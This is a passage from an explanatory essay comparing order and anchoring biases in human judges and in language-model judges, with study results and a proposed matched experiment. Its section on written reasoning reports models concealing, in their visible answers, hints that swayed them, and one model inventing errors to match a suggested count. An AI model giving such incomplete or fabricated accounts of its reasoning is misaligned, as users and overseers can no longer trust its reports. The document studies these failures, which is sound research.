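This explanation assumes that someone could roughly guess how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges did not know the details in advance, but the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might have given a hint. Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight. Favourable rulings declined in that simulation only when he made successive rulings slightly alike and, like the original graph, left out the last 5% of cases. The drop was then about 15 points. Leaving out the last cases removes too many favourable rulings because the case that uses up the remaining time is more likely to be a long, favourable one.

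Glöckner estimates that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points. It does not easily explain why judges started the day with a rate of 65%, since a case left over from the previous afternoon would not often go to the same panel the next morning. The original graph also makes the decline look larger than it was in most sessions, because its last points come from unusually long ones. Plotting only the first 80% of cases reduces the drop from 65 percentage points to about 45.

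The judges may therefore have become harsher during a session, but the study doesn't show by how much. Reanalysing the data might help, but Glöckner could not do this because Danziger and colleagues did not have permission to share it. The study is not good evidence that rulings depend on whether the judge has eaten recently.

Of 16 board members whom the researchers surveyed, 15 thought that a case's position made no difference. As with the students in the walking experiments, this shows an unnoticed influence only if the influence was real.

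### Random order, breaks and fixed examples

Canvas added an option to shuffle submissions in May 2024, after seeing a draft of the grading study, but KQED reports that it kept alphabetical order as the default. Shuffling would stop the same students from always being graded last, though it would not make any single mark fairer, because some students would still be graded late. Over ten assignments, each in a new random order, the variation due to position would be about a third as large in a student's average mark as in a single mark. Asylum seekers usually depend on one decision, so averaging would help them little. Random order also does not prevent alternation, which appeared in the loan experiment even though the files were in random order.

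A second grader who works through the pile in the opposite direction would help more. The assignment that is fifth for one grader is fifth from last for the other, so if both drift steadily at the same rate, averaging their marks cancels the drift. This doubles the grading. Dividing the pile among more people takes less work and means nobody reaches a fiftieth assignment, but the graders may differ in strictness.

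If fatigue causes order effects, breaks should help. They may also weaken the influence of one case on the next. Asylum judges' tendency to alternate between granting and denying asylum was about twice as strong between cases on the same day as between cases on consecutive days, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a laboratory study by Gold and Hester, people were less prone to the gambler's fallacy when the coin had "rested" between flips. But if graders are too generous at the start of a session, more breaks would lead to more overly generous grades. The parole data can't show whether breaks help, because the judges chose when to take them.

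Graders can also compare each piece of work with fixed examples, such as sample essays that a panel has already marked. This should limit drift and contrast, because all the work is compared with the same examples. The examples may act as anchors and pull marks toward them, but they would do so for the whole class. They can't remove a grader's expectation that a weak essay should follow a strong one. The umpires had a fixed standard, the strike zone, and still alternated their calls, mostly on pitches near its edge, so examples would probably help least with borderline work.

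## Are language-model judges swayed in the same ways?

Earlier text sways language-model judges, but not always in the same ways as people. In a 2026 experiment, a number from a random generator had almost no effect on the estimates of two recent models, whereas people's estimates shift toward a number from a wheel of fortune. Other models changed their verdicts because of an earlier score, the order of two answers, or the items they had already judged in the same conversation. Hardly any experiments have given people and models the same task, so it is hard to say which are swayed more.

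### How a language model acts as a judge

Developers use language models as judges in three main ways. The model can score one item against a marking guide (a *rubric*), choose the better of two items, or work through many items in one conversation. The third way is the cheapest because the developer sends the instructions and rubric only once.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text in the conversation so far, so an earlier score, the order of two essays or the model's own last verdict can change the probabilities. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) examined these probabilities in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* while GPT-4.1 marked a piece of creative writing out of 5. With no history in the prompt, the probability was 93% for a "5" and 7% for a "4". When the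 prompt described the piece as a revision and gave a low earlier score, a "4" became almost certain.

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software saves notes. A developer can therefore remove all carry-over between items by opening a fresh conversation for each one, whereas a human examiner cannot forget the last essay at will. Fresh conversations also let an experimenter ask the same model the same question after a low anchor and again after a high one, which does not work with people. But they do not remove effects that arise within a single prompt, such as those caused by the order of two answers.

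Some human experiments have no machine equivalent. A masked prime, for example, makes little sense for a model that receives every word of the prompt as input. The experiments below also differ from behavioural priming because the text they varied was mostly related to the judgment.

### Irrelevant numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 60 questions using the usual two-question procedure. They asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. The average anchoring index was 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They put the human index at 0.4 to 0.6, based on earlier experiments.

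The model figures are probably too high. Some estimates moved away from the anchor, which gives a negative index, and the researchers dropped the minus signs before averaging. Two questions with indices of 0.3 and −0.3 would therefore average 0.3 instead of zero. The researchers also chose questions that worked well for eliciting anchoring. The human figures come from different questions.

Another 40 questions used incidental anchors. For example, one prompt mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asked how much a pelican weighs. GPT-4o showed a clear effect on 13% of these questions, compared with 37% in the two-question procedure. The criteria for a clear effect differed somewhat, but the gap resembles the one in people, who are also much less affected by numbers they aren't asked to consider.

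In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer models in October and November 2026. Thirty of the 50 questions came from Huang and colleagues' set. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, and the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. One version of the prompt said that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator, and the other said that the same number came from a "reliable reference source".

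Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that large quantities would not dominate. An index of 0.43 means that, when the high anchor was 2.25 times as large as the low one, estimates were about 42% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. The table compares these results with the older ones and the human wheel-of-fortune result, but the formulas and questions differ, so only large differences between the results are meaningful.

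| Who estimated | Source of the number | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1974 | Wheel of fortune | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Not explained | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Not explained | 0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | Random generator | −0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | "Reliable" source | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | Random generator | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | "Reliable" source | 0.49 |
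| Gemini 3.8 Flash, more reasoning, 2026 | Random generator | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, more reasoning, 2026 | "Reliable" source | 0.01 |

Jhang's pilot test showed that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini already knew many of the answers, and an anchor should not move a judge who knows the answer. This may explain both Gemini results, but it cannot fully explain the result for GPT-6.1 Sol, because the same numbers moved its estimates a good deal when the prompt described their source as reliable. The answers from the two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, varied so much that the results are almost uninformative about them. For gpt-oss-120b, the confidence interval for random numbers ran from −0.92 to 0.97.

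GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore behaved as the "hint" explanation of anchoring predicts, and more consistently than people do. Their estimates moved toward a number that looked informative and hardly changed after one that did not. However, the prompt stated plainly that the uninformative number was random, and anchors in real prompts are seldom labelled this way.

A model's confidence may also affect how easily anchors sway it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models resisted anchors, while less confident models remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate.

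### An earlier score

An earlier mark is the anchor a judge is most likely to encounter in practice, for example when a program sends a rejected text back for revision and has a model mark it again. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another also labelled the text a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. This previous score was random but always below 4, and the prompt presented it as genuine.

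Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 0.71 points lower on average, GPT-4.1 0.41 points lower, and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.03. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed a high earlier score, and the longer prompt differed in other ways besides the number. If the number itself pulled the mark, a lower number should pull it further, but in the creative-writing example an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's mark rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, similar to an anchoring index of 0.27.

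The researchers tried two remedies on that summary. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the influence of the number to 0.51 per point and the overall drop in the mark from 0.43 points to 0.63. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed the influence of the number, but mentioning an earlier failed attempt still lowered the mark by about 0.46, whatever the number. Replications of Epley and Gilovich's work found that warnings don't help people much either.

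The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing campaign messages into three categories of compliance. Seeing a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The experiment didn't include the newest models, so it is unclear whether they still have the problem.

### Which answer comes first

A model that chooses between two texts should choose the same one in either order. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test of this in which three of the cheaper models judged pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs, and it chose the second summary in 273 and the first in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict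 depended on the order for 142 pairs, and it chose the second summary in 68 and the first in 38. In the rest of these pairs, the models showed no consistent preference for either position.

People choosing among identical pairs of stockings also tended to take the last one. For both people and models, position seems to matter most when the options are hard to tell apart. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias in models is strongest when two answers are close in quality, just as umpires alternated their calls most on pitches near the edge of the strike zone. *DIAL* (2026) adds that sensitivity to order varies between judges and tasks, so a figure for one model is a poor guide to another.

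Position can matter even when the model sees only one item. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the score a model gives depends on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores and the criteria. The usual remedy is to run every judgment in each order and average the results. Averaging helps cancel the effects of order, as it does when a second person grades the same pile in reverse, and in both cases the work at least doubles.

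### Earlier items in the same conversation

A model that judges a long list in one conversation is the closest machine equivalent of a grader with a pile of essays. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept or reject 30 research proposals, one after another. Each model judged the list in 200 random orders, which were the same for all three models.

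Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9). Part of this gap arises because every list contained the same 30 proposals, so the proposals left after a strong one are slightly weaker on average. This alone could produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 points.

Li and Ding avoided this problem with a regression like the one for prices and faces, adapted to yes-or-no answers. It estimates the quality of each proposal and the strictness of each run, then tests whether the previous verdict still matters. For all three models, accepting one proposal made accepting the next less likely. For Gemini the effect lasted one proposal, while Claude's verdicts also depended on the verdicts two and three places back. Li and Ding then used the fitted regressions to predict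 how verdicts would follow one another in 100 new lists, and 34 of the 36 observed rates fell within the predicted ranges.

The models therefore alternated, as the asylum judges, loan officers and umpires did. This is not enough to attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy. Li and Ding did not include the quality of the previous proposal in their regression, so they cannot distinguish a reaction to the last verdict from a contrast with the last proposal. Claude's longer memory would also fit a tendency to keep the share of acceptances steady, as a judge with a quota might.

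#### Long histories of "yes" or "no"

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, used more extreme conversation histories. Twelve models judged whether computer code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each test item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, with verdicts that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit ran each condition ten times and compared the majority verdicts.

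After earlier exchanges, a model's majority verdict differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of cases. The rate was about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains few of these changes, because a model's ten answers to the same item in a fresh conversation agreed about 97% of the time. Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as 50. The effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's answers varied even in a fresh conversation.

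The direction is less clear. Temkit concludes that earlier exchanges push models toward "no", but the reported scores imply a shift toward "yes". The share of "no" answers fell by 11 percentage points after mostly "no" verdicts and by 10 after an even split, while the share of "yes" answers rose by 5 after mostly "yes" verdicts. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 Nano's token probabilities, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of history. On this reading, the shift after mostly "no" verdicts is contrast and the shift after mostly "yes" verdicts is assimilation, so the presence of a history may matter more than its content.

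Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item, which is sound advice whatever the direction of the effect. The strongest models in the experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, have both since been superseded. Each was less affected than the smallest model from the same company, but both were still affected.

### Suggestive wording

A prompt can also suggest the answer. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts stated an error count that was two too high or two too low. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high number than with the low one, which is 82–94% of the four-error difference between the two numbers. For two Gemini models, the figure was only 4–5%.

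As an anchoring index, 0.82 to 0.94 would be far above the human figures, but the models may have been following an instruction, because the prompt asserted that the passage had "exactly" that many errors. The first Many Labs project also found unusually large anchoring effects when it told people which side of the anchor the answer lay on. Gemini's result doesn't show better judgment either, since both of its models reported two or three errors too few with every prompt.

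In one response, GPT-4o found one real error in a passage that had four. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. Giving the models the correct number made their counts much more accurate but hardly improved their corrections. An evaluation that checks only the count would therefore reward a model for repeating the number in the prompt.

In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), every model became more likely to choose a text that readers had endorsed, on every task. Changing the labels on the texts or the stated author moved scores by at most 1.6 percentage points. The wording of the question also mattered. One model often picked the same text as both the more helpful and the less helpful one, depending on which it was asked for.

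In a similar test in Jhang's 2026 experiment, the models read descriptions of 32 everyday decisions and gave the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. Labelling an option as the current arrangement, with a note that the label had been assigned at random, moved the probability by less than one point for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A recommendation from an independent adviser moved it by 50 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. As with the numbers, the models changed their answers when the prompt gave them a reason to. Whether 50 points is too much depends on how good the adviser is, which the prompt didn't specify.

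### Does the written reasoning mention the influence?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so when a hint changes the answer, researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They usually test this with multiple-choice questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, begins the prompt with a line in which a Stanford professor favours an option that the model did not choose without the hint. It then looks only at cases where the model switched to the professor's answer.

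*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, from models whose developers publish the weights. These models produce a "thinking" text, followed by the answer that a user reads:

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

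A user who read only the answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The thinking text mentioned it in 88%, but the researchers counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter test. It counts a mention only if the hint is a reason for the answer, so reasoning that mentions the hint and then dismisses it does not count.

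The opposite objection is that a model's reasoning can honestly describe how it reached its answer without mentioning the hint. A hint might, for example, lead the model to consider one option first and find real arguments for it. This resembles the selective-accessibility account of anchoring, in which people recall true facts that fit the anchor. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes tracing such an influence by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the likely answers begin to change.

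There is less evidence about anchors. Huang and colleagues checked DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for mentions of the anchor and found fewer on questions where anchoring was weak. This is consistent with the model giving the anchor less weight when it draws on other information, but it is only a correlation.

A model's written reasoning is easier to check than a human debriefing, because the researcher can remove the hint and run the same question again to get direct evidence of whether the hint mattered. In the Brussels walking experiments, nobody could tell whether there was an influence for the students to notice. The model's reasoning also comes before its answer and may help to produce it, so it is closer to asking people to think aloud as they work than to asking them to look back afterwards.

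Neither kind of report measures awareness. When a model's text omits a hint that influenced its answer, the explanation is incomplete, but the omission doesn't show that the influence was unconscious, and mentioning the hint wouldn't show awareness. People's reports also sometimes omit real influences and sometimes include false ones. In the letter-counting experiment, for example, some participants reported following hints that had no detectable effect on the group.

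### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of the experiments above gave people and models the same items in the same orders. Valencia-Clavijo mentions a comparison by Suri and colleagues of anchoring in people, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both models are long out of date. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a different effect, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in which a change of wording shifted moral decisions by 45% in models and 5% in people.

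*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a matched study of anchoring. It repeats Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 experiment with language models and checks whether the average pattern matches the original. In the 1995 experiment, 53 students estimated 15 quantities without an anchor, and the researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers as anchors for 103 others. Comparing models with those students is still not a matched study, because the models may have read about the experiment. A better study could go as follows.

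1. Write new items. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, kept the question about African countries in the United Nations as a check but left it out of the main analysis, because models may have met it in training. The main questions used other groups of countries, some with new pairs of anchors. The researchers should also test beforehand that neither the people nor the models know the answers.

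2. Measure each item's quality separately. For essays, this could be the average mark from a panel that takes no further part. Both sets of judges would then be compared against the same standard.

3. Use the same balanced orders for people and models. Li and Ding recommend a *Williams square*, which for four essays gives the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each essay appears once in every place and comes directly after each of the others once. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) applied the same principle to the sequence of calls to a model and then repeated the test on fresh items.

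4. Run the models twice, once with the whole list in a single conversation and once with a fresh conversation for each item. The difference is the carry-over. People cannot do the second version, but each essay comes first in one of the orders, so their marks for the first essay they see are free of carry-over too.

5. Repeat each condition many times, and count the repeats correctly. A hundred runs of GPT-4.1 say a lot about GPT-4.1 but do not amount to a hundred judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues had 185,271 valid responses but calculated their uncertainty from the 20 texts, since more runs cannot show how the effect would change with other texts.

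6. Fit the same regression to every judge, with the current item, the previous item and the previous response. Simple averages are not always enough. Li and Ding show that averaging over random orders can rank single items correctly but still misstate the difference between two groups, because the same carry-over changes the acceptance rate of a borderline item more than that of one the judge nearly always accepts.

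7. Report the spread between judges as well as the average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) does something like this for essays, treating each model as an examiner who may be harsh, lenient or unstable, with trained human markers as a benchmark. A new version of a model, or a new rubric, should count as a new judge.

To compare anchoring in people and models, researchers would also need a control group that sees no number, the same statement to both about where the number came from, and an anchoring index that can go negative when estimates move away from the anchor. At the end, they could ask people and models the same debriefing questions and check the answers against each judge's measured shift.
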